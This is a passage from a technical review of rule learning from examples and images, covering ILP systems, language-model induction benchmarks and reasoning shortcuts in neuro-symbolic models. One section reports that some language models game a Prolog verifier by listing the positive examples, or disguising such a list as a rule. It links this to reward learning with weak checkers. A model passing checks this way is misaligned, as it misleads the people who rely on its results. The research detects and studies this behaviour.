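2. It scores each question by how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the label. If half of the examples are positive, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A question that splits them into two equal groups, one 90% positive and the other 10%, reduces it to 0.47 bits and scores 0.53.
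3. It adds the question with the highest score to the tree and removes it from the candidates.
4. It sends the examples down both branches and continues there. Since the answers are probabilities, an example can go partly down each branch, and NeuID3 gives it less weight in training accordingly.

Matthias Möller and colleagues tested the method on Eleusis, a card game in which players try to discover a secret rule about which cards may follow which. Trained on 1,000 labelled pairs of card images, the trees outperformed an ordinary neural network on all eight secret rules. On a rule about colour and whether a number is odd or even, the trees reached an F1 score of 0.98 and the network 0.64. In a second test, Möller and colleagues replaced each value in tables of yes-or-no features with an image of a 0 or a 1. The trees lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy on average and the network about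 40. With the original features, the network had been about 2 points more accurate than the trees.

The trees took much longer to train than the network because NeuID3 retrains every candidate question at every point in the tree. On a wine dataset, the trees took 23 minutes and the network took 56 seconds.

Since NeuID3 chooses one question at a time, it can also miss questions that are only useful together. Suppose the secret rule is that two cards must differ in colour, and the candidate questions are whether the first card is red and whether the second is red. Neither answer alone helps predict the label, so both questions score zero. The Eleusis experiments largely avoid this problem because their questions are about both cards at once. Such a question may itself be a network that computes "some relation" between two ranks, which a person cannot read. Replacing it with a supplied rule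 made the trees easier to read and often more accurate. For the rule that face cards and number cards must alternate, the F1 score rose from 0.72 to 0.94 when Möller and colleagues supplied a rule that some property of the two cards must differ and had a network learn which property.

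## Can a language model find rules from examples?

The rule learners described so far choose among candidates that a person or a template has supplied. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, can write a whole rule at once. In the strict form of learning rules from examples, the model gets facts and labelled examples and must state one general rule, which a logic program then tests against the labels. This task differs from turning knowledge that someone has already written down into rules.

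A language model can also pick up a pattern without stating it, but a program cannot then test the unwritten rule. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models short descriptions of objects, such as "medium blue rectangle", with labels showing whether a made-up adjective applied to each one. The hidden meaning might be "same shape as a yellow object". The models then labelled further objects, and their answers matched people's at least as well as those of the best earlier models, which start with built-in logical operators.

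### Eastbound trains

Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, built a benchmark for the strict task, SLR-Bench, from an old machine learning puzzle about trains. Each train consists of cars with properties such as colour, length and type of wall. Some trains go east and the others west, and the model has to write a Prolog rule that picks out the eastbound ones, for example:

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red)`

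A program generates each puzzle by making up a hidden rule, then creating random trains and labeling them with the rule until it has enough in each direction. The puzzles need no human labeling and are very unlikely to appear in a model's training text. Prolog checks the answer and accepts any rule that covers every eastbound train and no westbound one, even if it differs from the hidden rule.

The 1,000 test puzzles span 20 levels in four tiers: basic, easy, medium and hard. In the five basic levels, each westbound train is a copy of an eastbound one with only the properties in the hidden rule changed, so comparing the two nearly reveals the rule. From level 6 on, the trains are random, and a language model writes 30% of the hidden rules to include features such as arithmetic and recursion. Later levels also have more trains, more properties and longer rules.

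In 2025, GPT-4o solved 93% of the basic puzzles, 29% of the easy ones, 2% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Every rule it wrote was valid Prolog, so it failed because it couldn't find the pattern. Models that reason at length before they answer did far better. OpenAI's o3 solved 45% of the hard puzzles and GPT-5 solved 46%, although o3's answers to the 1,000 puzzles cost $207. Helff and colleagues reported their results under the heading "LLMs Can't Do Induction at Scale", a conclusion that later work has superseded.

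In *ReaComp*, Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b up to 32 attempts per puzzle. The model either started afresh on each attempt or received the judge's feedback on its previous attempts. Both settings used about 225 million tokens (pieces of text), but feedback doubled the score on the hard tier, from 17.2% to 34.4%, so the extra attempts alone do not explain the gain.

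Naik and colleagues then gave a coding agent about 100 records of the model's reasoning, successful and unsuccessful, and had it write an ordinary search program. That program solved 46.8% of the hard puzzles without calling a language model. On the medium tier it solved only 48.4%, while the model solved 84.4%. When the program went first and the model tried only the puzzles the program had failed, the two solved 58% of the hard tier for about $15 in total.

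| System | All puzzles | Hard tier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt (2025) | 31% | 0% |
| o3, one attempt (2025) | 78% | 45% |
| GPT-5, one attempt (2025) | 77% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 32 separate attempts (2026) | 69% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 32 attempts with feedback (2026) | 80% | 34% |
| Search program alone (2026) | 68% | 47% |
| Search program, then gpt-oss-120b with feedback (2026) | 87% | 58% |

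### Sending the errors back

Batzoglou (2026), in *INDUCTION*, tested models on rules that need "for all" as well as "there is". In the main version of the task, each puzzle shows several small worlds of up to 12 objects, with two properties, P and Q, and two relations, R and S. Some objects are labeled, and the model must write one formula that is true of exactly those objects in every world. A typical hidden formula is true of an object x if everything R links x to is linked by S to something. A common mistake was to replace "everything" with "something". GPT-4o solved none of the 375 puzzles, GPT-5.4 43.5% and Grok 4 50.7%. A search program built for these puzzles solved 65.9%, with half an hour for each.

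The newest results on such puzzles, from August 2026, come from a loop that Batzoglou (2026), in *Hypothesis Frontier*, put around the model:

1. The model writes a formula.
2. A checker evaluates it on every object and lists the objects it wrongly includes and wrongly leaves out.
3. If there are errors, a repair program tries small edits. It can add a condition that removes wrongly included objects, or an alternative that brings in missing ones. It keeps an edit only if the formula then makes fewer errors, or makes the same number and is simpler.
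4. The best formula so far goes into the next prompt, together with its remaining errors. The model gets at most six calls.
5. Once a formula fits, another program shortens it without changing any of its answers on the given worlds.

Popper's search must obey its constraints, whereas a language model receives its errors only as text, which it may ignore, and it is not guaranteed to find a rule even if one exists. However, the model can directly propose a complicated formula that a search from small to large would take very long to reach.

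On 64 puzzles chosen for their difficulty, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 37 at the first attempt, 50 when the original prompt was repeated up to six times, and 57 (89.1%) with the loop. Claude Fable 5 went from 26 to 48 with the loop. In all nine comparisons that used the same model and puzzles, the loop beat plain repetition by 6 to 25 percentage points. The experiment does not separate the effect of the feedback from that of the repair program, which reduced the errors in most wrong formulas but fully corrected only 1% to 8% of them.

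### Rules from pictures

With images, the model can also get the facts wrong. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ILP-CoT, a system in which a multimodal language model, one that accepts images as well as text, lists facts about each image and suggests some plausible rules. A program keeps only the form of these suggestions, so "dogs are blue" becomes "? are ?", and Metagol uses this form as a metarule to find the final rule. If Metagol finds no rule that fits the facts, the system asks the model about each fact again separately, then drops the least relevant predicates, and finally starts over with new ones.

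Peng and colleagues tested ILP-CoT on CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes with misleading regularities. For instance, large cubes are always grey in the training images but not in the test images. With a small model, Qwen-7B, ILP-CoT classified 81.9% of the test images correctly. When the model wrote the final rule itself and the other steps stayed the same, accuracy was 35.9%, below the 51.6% it got by classifying the images directly. Replacing the search system Metagol with Popper lowered ILP-CoT's accuracy to 46.7%.

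In *Think-Verify-Revise*, Afshari, Basci and colleagues (2026) have a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, propose rules for Sudoku boards made of images. The model receives three labelled four-by-four boards and five predicates, which state whether two cells share a row, column, block, location or value. It proposes one rule, which a program turns into a Logic Tensor Network and trains together with a small image network on labelled boards. The next prompt includes the rule and its score.

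The loop found a correct rule for boards of handwritten digits after 19 attempts, for letters after 13 and for Japanese characters after 9. The three rules are worded differently, but all mean that no two cells in the same row, column or block can have the same value. For pictures of clothing, the loop found only part of the rule within the limit of 20 attempts.

The method uses more supervision than three examples. The loop stops when a rule separates valid from corrupted boards well enough on the test set, so the labels of 200 more boards help to select the rule. The rules of Sudoku are also almost certainly in the model's training data, and a predicate for "same block" is a strong hint. Recall may therefore be as good an explanation of the result as induction. A made-up puzzle with the same predicates would be a better test.

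### A rule or a list of answers?

A learner can meet the conditions of an ILP task just by listing the positive examples, and some language models do this. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), from the developers of SLR-Bench, reports answers to the benchmark's puzzles that simply state `eastbound(train0)`, `eastbound(train1)` and so on. Other answers disguise the list as a rule under which a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of the other listed cars, all of which belong to the eastbound trains.

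They propose renaming the objects as a check. If train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1 throughout the puzzle, while red stays red, a rule about red cars still works but a list of names fails. An answer that passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one is a shortcut. Forbidding all constants, as many ILP systems do, would also block these lists, but would rule out "red" as well.

With this check, GPT-5 solved 50% of the hard puzzles and used shortcuts on four of all 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 nano solved 3% of the 250 hard puzzles and used shortcuts on 184 of them. GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high, most of them on hard puzzles. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models used none. The 2025 scores do not seem to count shortcuts as correct. GPT-5 nano scored 2% on the hard puzzles that year, and its 184 shortcuts would have raised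 that to more than 70%.

Helff and colleagues attribute the lists to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward whenever a program accepts its answer. To test this, they trained two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, one with a program that checked each rule on the original puzzle and the other with a program that checked it on a renamed version. About halfway through the 500 training steps, the first copy's reward kept rising while its score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy showed no gap. This is good evidence that a weak checking program can teach a model to list answers, but it doesn't show that this always happens. Two of the three Olmo models trained this way produced no lists.

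Renaming cannot catch every rule that merely fits the examples. A model can describe each positive example by its peculiarities, for instance "has a short red car and a long blue one, or has three green cars". This formula contains no names, so renaming does not affect it, but it is hardly more general than a list. The formulas in Batzoglou's puzzles cannot contain names, and models still overfit. With the loop, GPT-5.6 Sol found 57 formulas that solved their puzzles, but only 21 were also correct on all the new worlds from the same generator. Plain repetition had given 50 solutions, 19 of which were correct on all the new worlds, so the loop gave seven more solutions but only two more that generalised.

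A formula's length is a good warning sign that it will fail on new worlds. Sol's solutions averaged 197 elements even after simplification. Across all the models, every formula no longer than the hidden one was right on all the new worlds, but at most 1.7% of those more than 25 elements longer were. Hard puzzles could produce both long formulas and failures, but Batzoglou also compared different models' solutions to the same puzzle. The compact solutions fitted 86.9% of new worlds and the long ones 12.5%. The puzzle generator uses only fairly short hidden formulas, which favours short answers, so the link may be weaker where the true rule is long.

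Naik and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They applied their search programs, built for artificial string puzzles, to the sound changes that turn an ancestral language's words into those of its descendants. The programs solved about 70% of the cases, but only about 30% when the rules had to be compact. The other solutions relied on patches for individual words.

### Is induction harder for them than deduction?

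Some language models have now been shown to find general rules from examples. GPT-5's rules for half of the hard train puzzles still held after renaming, and 21 of Sol's formulas held on worlds it had not seen. Rader and Russo write that language models "have only been shown to generate deductive proofs rather than general knowledge". That may have been fair for the systems in their survey, but it is no longer true of language models in general.

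It is less clear whether induction is still harder than deduction. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B scored 55% on induction and 33% on deduction, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 32% and 14%. But the two scores come from different tasks, and a designer can make either kind as hard as they like. The survey *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) finds few experiments that compare the same models on different types of reasoning under the same conditions. SLR-Bench's generator could provide such a comparison, because it stores the hidden rule for every puzzle. Researchers could give a model the rule and ask which trains go east, or give it the labelled trains and ask for the rule.

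## Can a system learn its concepts and its rules together?

Most of the rule learners described so far start from facts that are already correct, or nearly so. A system that starts from images labelled only with final answers faces the chicken-and-egg problem again, since it needs rules to train its network and a trained network to learn its rules. Suppose three images show a 1, a 2 and a 3, and the label is 6. If the network reads the digits correctly, both addition and multiplication fit the label. If it misreads them as 2, 2 and 3, the label instead fits a rule that multiplies the last two digits and ignores the first. Dai and Muggleton (2020), in *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data*, use this example to argue that a system cannot work out the digits and the rule independently.

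A staged system avoids the circular dependency between concepts and rules by first using a network to recognise the concepts and then learning the rules. A joint system has only the final labels and has to improve both parts at once.

### Concepts first, rules afterwards

FFNSL is the simplest staged system. It trains an ordinary classifier on labelled images, takes the most likely class for each new image, and passes these predictions as facts to ILASP or FastLAS, two programs that search for ASP rules. Rader and Russo report that rule learning still worked well when a change in the images made the classifier much less accurate.

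NeSyGPT replaces the classifier with BLIP, a model trained on general images and text. It prompts BLIP with a question such as "What number is this?" and matches the reply to the closest concept on a fixed list. Recognising the suit and rank of playing cards also required fine-tuning BLIP on labelled cards. Embed2Rule needs BLIP for only a few images. It trains a network on the final labels, groups the network's internal representations of the images into clusters, and has BLIP name a sample from each cluster. An optimisation program then gives each cluster the name that best agrees with BLIP's answers.

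Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, tested how few concept labels a staged system needs. Their network divides a picture into ten slots, each meant to hold one object, and learns mainly by reconstructing the picture from the slots. For a small share of the pictures, it also gets labels for the objects' shapes, colours, sizes, materials and positions. Popper then learns a rule from the facts that the network extracts. The pictures came from CLEVR, a set of 70,000 computer-generated scenes of simple solids, so 1% of the labels covers 700 pictures.

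| Pictures with concept labels | Shape correct | Colour correct | Size correct | Hardest rule that Popper learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | 22% | 88% | There is a yellow sphere |
| about 25% | 84% | 82% | 98% | There is a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere |
| 75% | 89% | 89% | 98% | A blue sphere is in front of a yellow cube |

Longer rules need more accurate labels because each added property is another chance for error. If the errors were independent, a network trained with 1% of the labels would get the colour, shape and size of two objects all correct only 2% of the time, and one trained with 25% would do so 45% of the time. Popper found the yellow sphere rule at 1% even though the colours were wrong almost four times in five. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this success to the shapes, which were fairly reliable. But one easy rule is weak evidence that 1% is enough,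 and their two harder rules suggest it is not.

### MetaAbd: the most probable pair of rule and digits

MetaAbd, the system that Dai and Muggleton built, uses no concept labels. It treats the rule and the digits as two unknowns and looks for the most probable combination. Each round of training has five steps:

1. MetaAbd proposes a rule, using metarules and supplied predicates such as addition and multiplication. It does not yet commit to any digits.
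2. It applies the rule with the digits as unknowns, which produces equations. If the rule is to add up all the digits and three images have the label 6, the equations are A + B = N and N + C = 6.
3. A constraint solver finds digits that satisfy the equations.
4. MetaAbd scores each combination by multiplying the network's probability for the digits by 6/(πc)², where c is the size of the rule. Doubling a rule's size therefore cuts this factor to a quarter.
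5. The network trains on the digits from the best combination.

When the network is confident that the first two images show a 2 and a 3, the rule implies that the third is a 1, even if the network is unsure about that image. This is abduction, as in the label-correcting method described earlier, except that the rule is now also a guess.

Proposing the rule first greatly reduces the number of readings to consider. Five images of digits can be read in 100,000 ways, but only 3,246 of these add up to 15 and 20 multiply to 15. Dai and Muggleton report that MetaAbd gets stuck in local optima more often on sums than on products, because many more readings remain plausible.

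The system trained on 3,000 sequences of two to five MNIST digits, labelled only with their sum or product. It learned a recursive program for each operation, and its network recognised 95.3% of single digits after training on sums and 97.7% after training on products. On sequences of 100 digits, which add up to about 450, its sums were off by 6.6 on average, compared with 450 for a standard recurrent network.

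Results improved a great deal when Dai and Muggleton first trained the network on one labelled image of each digit. This gave only 20% to 35% accuracy, but joint training on sums raised it to 98.1%, and the average error on 100 digits fell to 4.7. This version of the method is slightly staged, because the network is trained on digits before joint training begins.

MetaAbd can also reuse what it learns. In a sorting task, it first learned a predicate for "already in order" from fewer than 20 examples, then used it in a sorting program. The network learned to compare two images without being told whether the relation was "greater than" or "less than". The system ordered 91.8% of five-image lists correctly, compared with 88.3% for NeuralSort, a neural method with a sorting operation built in.

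### NSIL: correcting the rule after each round

MetaAbd trains on one reading per example, so an early wrong choice can persist. NSIL, which Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data*, introduced, trains the network on every reading that the current rule allows, weighted by probability. It then revises the rule:

1. ILASP or FastLAS finds a short rule that can produce every label in the data. For sums of two digits, as explained earlier, the labels already favour addition.
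2. The network trains for one pass through the data with this rule.
3. For each combination of digits and label, NSIL keeps one example for the combination and one against it, each with a weight from 0 to 100. It updates these weights from the system's errors and the network's confidence.
4. The rule learner looks for the rule with the lowest total of its own length and the weights of the examples it gets wrong. Training then returns to step 2.

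Cunnington and colleagues illustrate the weights with a faulty rule that gives 3 for the pairs (0, 4), (1, 2) and (2, 3). The system gets 95% of the examples labelled 3 wrong, so NSIL divides 95 among the three pairs, giving each a weight of about 32 against it. But whenever the label is 3, the network reads the images as 1 and 2, with 75% confidence. NSIL therefore puts a weight of 75 in favour of (1, 2) and lowers the weight against it to 0. The next rule will tend to keep (1, 2) and drop the other two pairs. When the rule is correct, the error rate is 5% and the confidence is 98%. All four correct pairs then have a weight of 98 in their favour and none against, so the rule stays.

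The network's confidence is meant to correct the rule, but it comes from training with that same rule, so a network that has adapted to a wrong rule could end up supporting it.

On MetaAbd's sum task, NSIL's network recognised 98.4% of digits, and its average error on 100 digits was 4.0. To measure the drawbacks of joint learning, Cunnington and colleagues compared NSIL with NeurASP, which was given the rule, and with FFNSL, which was given a network trained on labelled digits. One task was two-digit addition. The other was Even9Plus, where the answer is the second digit if the first is even, and the second digit plus 9 otherwise.

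| | Addition, 24,000 pairs | Addition, 1,200 pairs | Even9Plus, 24,000 pairs | Even9Plus, 1,200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSIL (neither given) | 97.6% | 87.8% | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| NeurASP (rule given) | 97.6% | 91.5% | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| FFNSL (digit labels given) | 97.5% | 91.5% | 98.1% | 93.5% |

With plenty of data, learning the concepts and rules together did not lower accuracy. With little data, it lowered accuracy by about four points on addition but not on Even9Plus, although Even9Plus has the more complicated rule. The difference comes from the labels. In Even9Plus, a label of 4 or 13 means that the second digit is a 4, and only the label 9 leaves two possibilities, a 9 after an even digit or a 0 after an odd one. In the addition task, the label 9 fits ten pairs of digits.

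NSIL can also learn rules that provide more information than its training labels. In the hitting set task, each example is a collection of sets of digits, and the system must decide whether some choice of at most two digits includes a member of every set. The digits 1 and 4 work for {1}, {1, 3} and {4}, but no two digits work for {1}, {2, 3} and {4}. NSIL trained on 1,502 collections with yes-or-no labels and answered 99.6% of new ones correctly. Because its rule is an answer set program, the solver can also list all the solutions for a collection, although no training example included a solution.

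### NeuralFastLAS: every useful rule at once

NSIL searches for a new rule in every round. NeuralFastLAS, which Charalambous, Aspis and Russo (2023), in *NeuralFastLAS*, developed, searches once, keeps a set of candidate rules, and lets training choose among them:

1. It lists every combination of concepts that each example could contain.
2. It builds the most specific rules that derive a correct label for some combination, and also those that derive a wrong one.
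3. It generalises the rules that derive correct labels.
4. It shortens them and discards any rule that must be wrong on some example. The rule "the answer is the first digit" fails on a pair labelled 11, whatever the two digits are.
5. It trains the network with all the remaining rules, and learns a probability for each rule at the same time.
6. It selects the shortest set of rules that best fits the trained network's predictions.

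The fifth step extends the training signal of a supplied rule. In the worked example from the section on given rules, addition would produce the label 3 with probability 0.46, given the network's outputs. Multiplication could produce it only from 1 and 3 or from 3 and 1, with total probability 0.09. If both rules start with a probability of 0.5, the label raises the probability of addition to 0.23 / 0.275 = 0.84. Training moves the rule probabilities in that direction and moves each image's digit probabilities towards a mixture of those implied by the two rules.

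Charalambous and colleagues prove that the reduced set always contains an optimal solution, so a wrong early guess cannot remove the correct rule as long as the language bias allowed it. However, NeuralFastLAS cannot learn recursive rules, so it could not learn MetaAbd's program for sums of any length.

### Deep Symbolic Learning: a table instead of a rule

*Deep Symbolic Learning* (Daniele, Campari and colleagues, 2022) avoids searching through a rule language by storing the rule as a table. For adding two digits, the table is ten by ten, and each cell holds one of the 19 possible sums. The system starts with no knowledge of arithmetic and has to learn the contents of the cells.

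For each image, the network gives a confidence to every internal symbol, and the system usually picks the symbol with the highest confidence. During training it sometimes picks at random, to explore alternatives. The two symbols select a cell, and the number in the cell is the answer. The confidence in the answer is the lower of the confidences in the two symbols, so if those are 0.9 and 0.6, it is 0.6. Choosing a symbol has no gradient, but the confidence does, so training can lower the confidence after a wrong answer, which makes the same choice less likely next time. The system chooses the contents of the cells in the same way.

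The user only has to set an upper limit on the number of symbols. Daniele and colleagues found that the system learns to ignore the extra symbols if the limit is too high. The names of the symbols are arbitrary, so symbol 7 can stand for images of a 3 if the table is arranged to match.

Cunnington and colleagues object that a table is less expressive than a program and does not generalise beyond the task it was trained on. This objection is fair for a single table, which has no cell for a digit absent from its training data. However, Daniele and colleagues also apply tables repeatedly along a sequence. With one table for the digit and one for the carry, a system trained on short numbers could add longer ones, although Daniele and colleagues had to supply the pattern of repetition.

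### When the final label carries little information

Rader and Russo collected accuracies from many papers, including some in which researchers ran each other's systems. A dash means they list no result.

| Task | NSIL (joint) | NeuralFastLAS (joint) | FFNSL (staged) | NeSyGPT (staged) | Embed2Rule (staged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98% | – | – | – | – |
| Sum of three digits | 8% | 93% | – | – | – |
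| a × b + c | 87% | 97% | – | – | – |
| Even9Plus | 90% | 98% | 90% | 95% | – |
| Hitting sets, five digits | 100% | – | – | – | 99% |
| Is a 4 × 4 Sudoku valid? | 50% | – | 100% | – | 98% |
| Is a 9 × 9 Sudoku valid? | 50% | – | 100% | – | 78% |
| Follow suit, 4 players | 25% | – | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Follow suit, 10 players | 10% | – | 100% | 100% | – |

Differences of a few points in the table mean little. NSIL's developers measured 98% on Even9Plus, but the table lists 90%. FFNSL's figures also make it look better than it is, because they measure whether the learned rule is correct and leave out the network's mistakes on individual images.

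NSIL's 8% on three-digit sums is about what a system would get by always answering 13, the sum of 75 of the 1,000 possible triples. Rader and Russo attribute failures of joint learning in general to local minima. Here, a plausible cause is that the labels no longer identify addition as the only possible rule. If the search space includes multiplication, a × b + c can also produce every number from 0 to 27. NeuralFastLAS would keep both rules until training had separated them, whereas NSIL has to start with one.

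In the game Follow Suit, each of four players lays down a card, and the highest card in the suit of the first card wins. The label gives only the winner's position. There are 6,497,400 ordered ways to draw four cards from a pack, so each of the four labels fits about 1.6 million of them on average. The label therefore supplies at most 2 of the 22.6 bits needed to identify the cards. In the task of adding two digits, the label supplies about 4 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify the digits.

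The game's symmetry makes the start of training even harder. An untrained network gives every card about the same probability, and the rule treats the four suits alike, so learning who won leaves each suit as likely as before. The network therefore gets no signal about suits and only a weak one about ranks, since winning cards tend to be high.

Supplying the correct rule does not solve this problem. NeurASP was given the rule and also scored 25% with four players and 10% with ten, the same as guessing. The staged systems succeed because their networks can already recognise the cards. The results were similar on a hitting set task with 38 kinds of plant photographs. FFNSL and NeSyGPT learned the rules from recognised concepts and reached 98% and 99%, while NeurASP, which had the rules but no concept labels, reached 64%.

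Joint learning can succeed even when the label has few possible values. In the five-digit hitting set task, the answer is only yes or no, but four images of five possible digits can be read in at most 625 ways. Success depends on how many readings of the images fit each label, which a designer can estimate before training.

### From digits to shapes and surveillance video

According to Rader and Russo, no ASP-based system has learned concepts from final labels alone on anything harder than 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. Two projects from 2026 try other kinds of data with other rule languages.

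*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) introduces γILP, which learns rules about unlabelled images. Its training data may state, for example, that the number in one image comes directly after the number in another, without identifying either number. A pre-trained vision network turns the images into vectors, and γILP groups these into ten clusters that serve as the digits. A second network learns which conditions belong in the rule, while training also adjusts the clusters. γILP learned complete rules for "odd", "even", "less than" and "predecessor". Its rules for divisibility by 3 and by 5 were correct but missed some cases, because the full rules need at least four and six variables respectively, more than it could handle in the time allowed. GPT-5 found complete rules for all six tasks from the same kind of data, with the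 names of the relations scrambled.

γILP can also start without any relations. Gao and colleagues gave it 30 pictures of coloured shapes, half of which followed a hidden pattern. It learned a rule with an unnamed predicate, such as "the picture contains an object from cluster Z". A multimodal language model then looked at the objects in cluster Z and named the property "triangle". In the best of ten runs, γILP classified every test picture correctly for the patterns "contains a triangle" and "contains something red". For a pattern that required two different pairs of shapes, its best accuracy was 75%, and the rule described only one of the pairs.

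Dubrovin and colleagues tested XLOG on CAVIAR, a set of surveillance videos in which the task is to detect when two people are meeting. Earlier rule learners used a predicate for "close" that a person had defined with a distance threshold. XLOG instead learned the predicate with a small network, which took the two people's coordinates as input and was trained only on how well the resulting rules explained the labelled meetings. It learned that two people are meeting if they are close and either both active or both inactive. The average F1 score over three test splits was 0.83 with the learned predicate and 0.79 with the hand-set one, but the scores differed on only one split.

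XLOG received the people's coordinates and their activity states, such as active or inactive, as input, so this is less than learning from raw video. The result also did not carry over to a harder version of the task, in which XLOG had to learn when a meeting begins and assume that it continues until a rule ends it. In ten-fold cross-validation, the hand-set predicate reached an F1 of 0.73 and the learned one 0.001. Dubrovin and colleagues attribute this to how XLOG selects rules. Each training split contained only a few moments when a meeting began, and the learned predicate covered too few of them, so XLOG rejected the rule in nine of the ten splits.

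They also found that some videos in the public data appeared in both the training and the test set. When they removed the duplicates and kept related scenes together, the F1 for meetings fell to 0, even with the hand-set predicate. One group of scenes contained 1,323 of the 1,812 frames that showed a meeting, and the rule that XLOG learned from it matched no meetings outside that group.

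## Do the learned symbols mean what they seem to mean?

A system that learns its concepts from final labels gets no direct feedback on them. It may predict every label correctly while its symbol "3" stands for something other than images of a 3. This cannot happen in MNIST addition if the same network reads each image separately. A pair of 3s has the label 6, and 3 is the only digit that gives 6 when added to itself. The same argument works for the other nine digits, so a network that gets every sum right must read every digit correctly.

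Most labels carry less information. Suppose they show only whether the sum of two digits is odd or even, and a person supplies the correct rule for that. The network could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. It would then read a 7 and a 2 as 1 and 0, whose sum is also odd. The system would predict every label correctly, although the network would identify only two of the ten digits correctly. Marconato, Teso and colleagues call such a solution a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. More data of the same kind would not remove it, because the system makes no errors for training to correct.

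Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate the danger with a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network reports a red light whenever it detects either one, the car stops at the right times but gives the wrong reason when it stops for a pedestrian. Suppose a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the street. In an emergency with a pedestrian ahead, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the car drives on. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would not prevent this, because it would apply to the symbol "pedestrian" and not to people in the road.

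### When the rule is wrong too

If the system also has to learn the rule, the concepts and the rule can be wrong in ways that fit together. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call this a joint reasoning shortcut. Their example is the odd-or-even task with one kind of pair missing from the training data, an even digit followed by an odd one. A system could learn to read each digit as 0 or 1 and subtract the second from the first:

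| Digits | Readings | Difference | Correct label (1 = odd sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 7 (not in training) | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |

This system gets every training pair right and every (even, odd) pair wrong. If it were given the correct rule, the same readings would cause no errors on this task, since 0 and 1 have an odd sum in either order. They would cause errors only if someone reused the network for another purpose, such as adding the digits.

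### What counts as the right meaning

Since a system that chooses its own symbols can name them arbitrarily, a definition of correct concepts has to allow renaming. Bortolotti and colleagues write g for the true concepts in an input, α for the map from true concepts to learned symbols, β for the learned rule and β* for the correct one. The system has the intended semantics if

α(g) = ψ(π(g))

β(c) = β*(π⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c)))

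Here π may change the order of the concepts, for example by swapping the first and second digits, and ψ renames the values of each concept one-to-one. The learned rule must undo both changes and then apply the correct rule. The odd-or-even reading fails this test because it gives five digits the same name, and no renaming can separate them. A joint reasoning shortcut is any combination of α and β that fits the training data perfectly without having the intended semantics. The concepts, the rule, or both may be wrong.

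Shortcuts can also be mixtures. A network might read some images of a 3 as 3 and others as 1, or give both readings some probability for every image. There are infinitely many mixtures, but Bortolotti and colleagues prove that nobody has to check them. It is enough to look at deterministic shortcuts, which always read the same digits in the same way and always draw the same conclusion from the same reading. A task has only finitely many of these. If it has none, every system that fits the labels perfectly has the intended semantics. The theorem needs three assumptions:

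1. The input always determines the concepts. An image that could be a 1 or a 7 violates this.
2. The concepts always determine the label, so the labels contain no noise.
3. If two readings lead to different labels, splitting the probability between them never makes the system more confident than the better of the two readings would alone.

The proof shows that a network mixing the correct reading with a wrong one cannot fit the training data perfectly. Since the task has no deterministic shortcuts, the wrong reading gives a wrong label for at least one combination of digits in the training data. If the network uses the wrong reading for some images of that combination, it gets their labels wrong. If it splits the probability between the two readings within each image, the third assumption keeps the probability of the correct label below 1.

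DeepProbLog meets the third assumption because the probability it gives a label is a weighted average over the readings. If it puts 0.6 on a reading that makes the sum even and 0.4 on one that makes it odd, it gives "even" a probability of 0.6. Deep Symbolic Learning, which stores its rule as a table, also meets the assumption. Bortolotti and colleagues note that the guarantee does not cover systems that violate the assumption, which can have mixed shortcuts even where there are no deterministic ones.

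### How many shortcuts there are

In the odd-or-even task with the correct rule supplied, the network must either keep every digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) or change every digit's parity to fit all the labels, since two changes cancel out in the sum. Each of the ten digits has five possible readings in either case, so 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 ways of reading the digits fit. One of these is correct, and the rest are shortcuts.

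Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts and about 100,000 joint shortcuts for the digits 0 to 4, but these figures fit the digits 0 to 3. For those four digits, 2 × 2⁴ = 32 readings fit the labels, or 64 if the system may also report the two digits in reverse order. One of these is correct, which leaves the 63 shortcuts given in the paper's appendix. For the digits 0 to 4, the same calculation gives 179 shortcuts, or 359 with reversed order. The appendix gives an estimate of 370 ± 15, along with 116 million joint shortcuts.

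Most of the joint shortcuts differ only in parts of the learned rule that are never used. With four digits, the learned rule is a table of 16 cells. A network that uses one symbol for even digits and one for odd digits reaches only four of them. The other 12 can contain anything, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 different tables with identical behaviour. When Bortolotti and colleagues leave out such duplicates, about 127 of the 111,000 joint shortcuts remain, roughly twice the number found when the rule is supplied. Still, anyone reading the table to find out what the system learned will also see the 12 meaningless cells.

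### What systems actually learn

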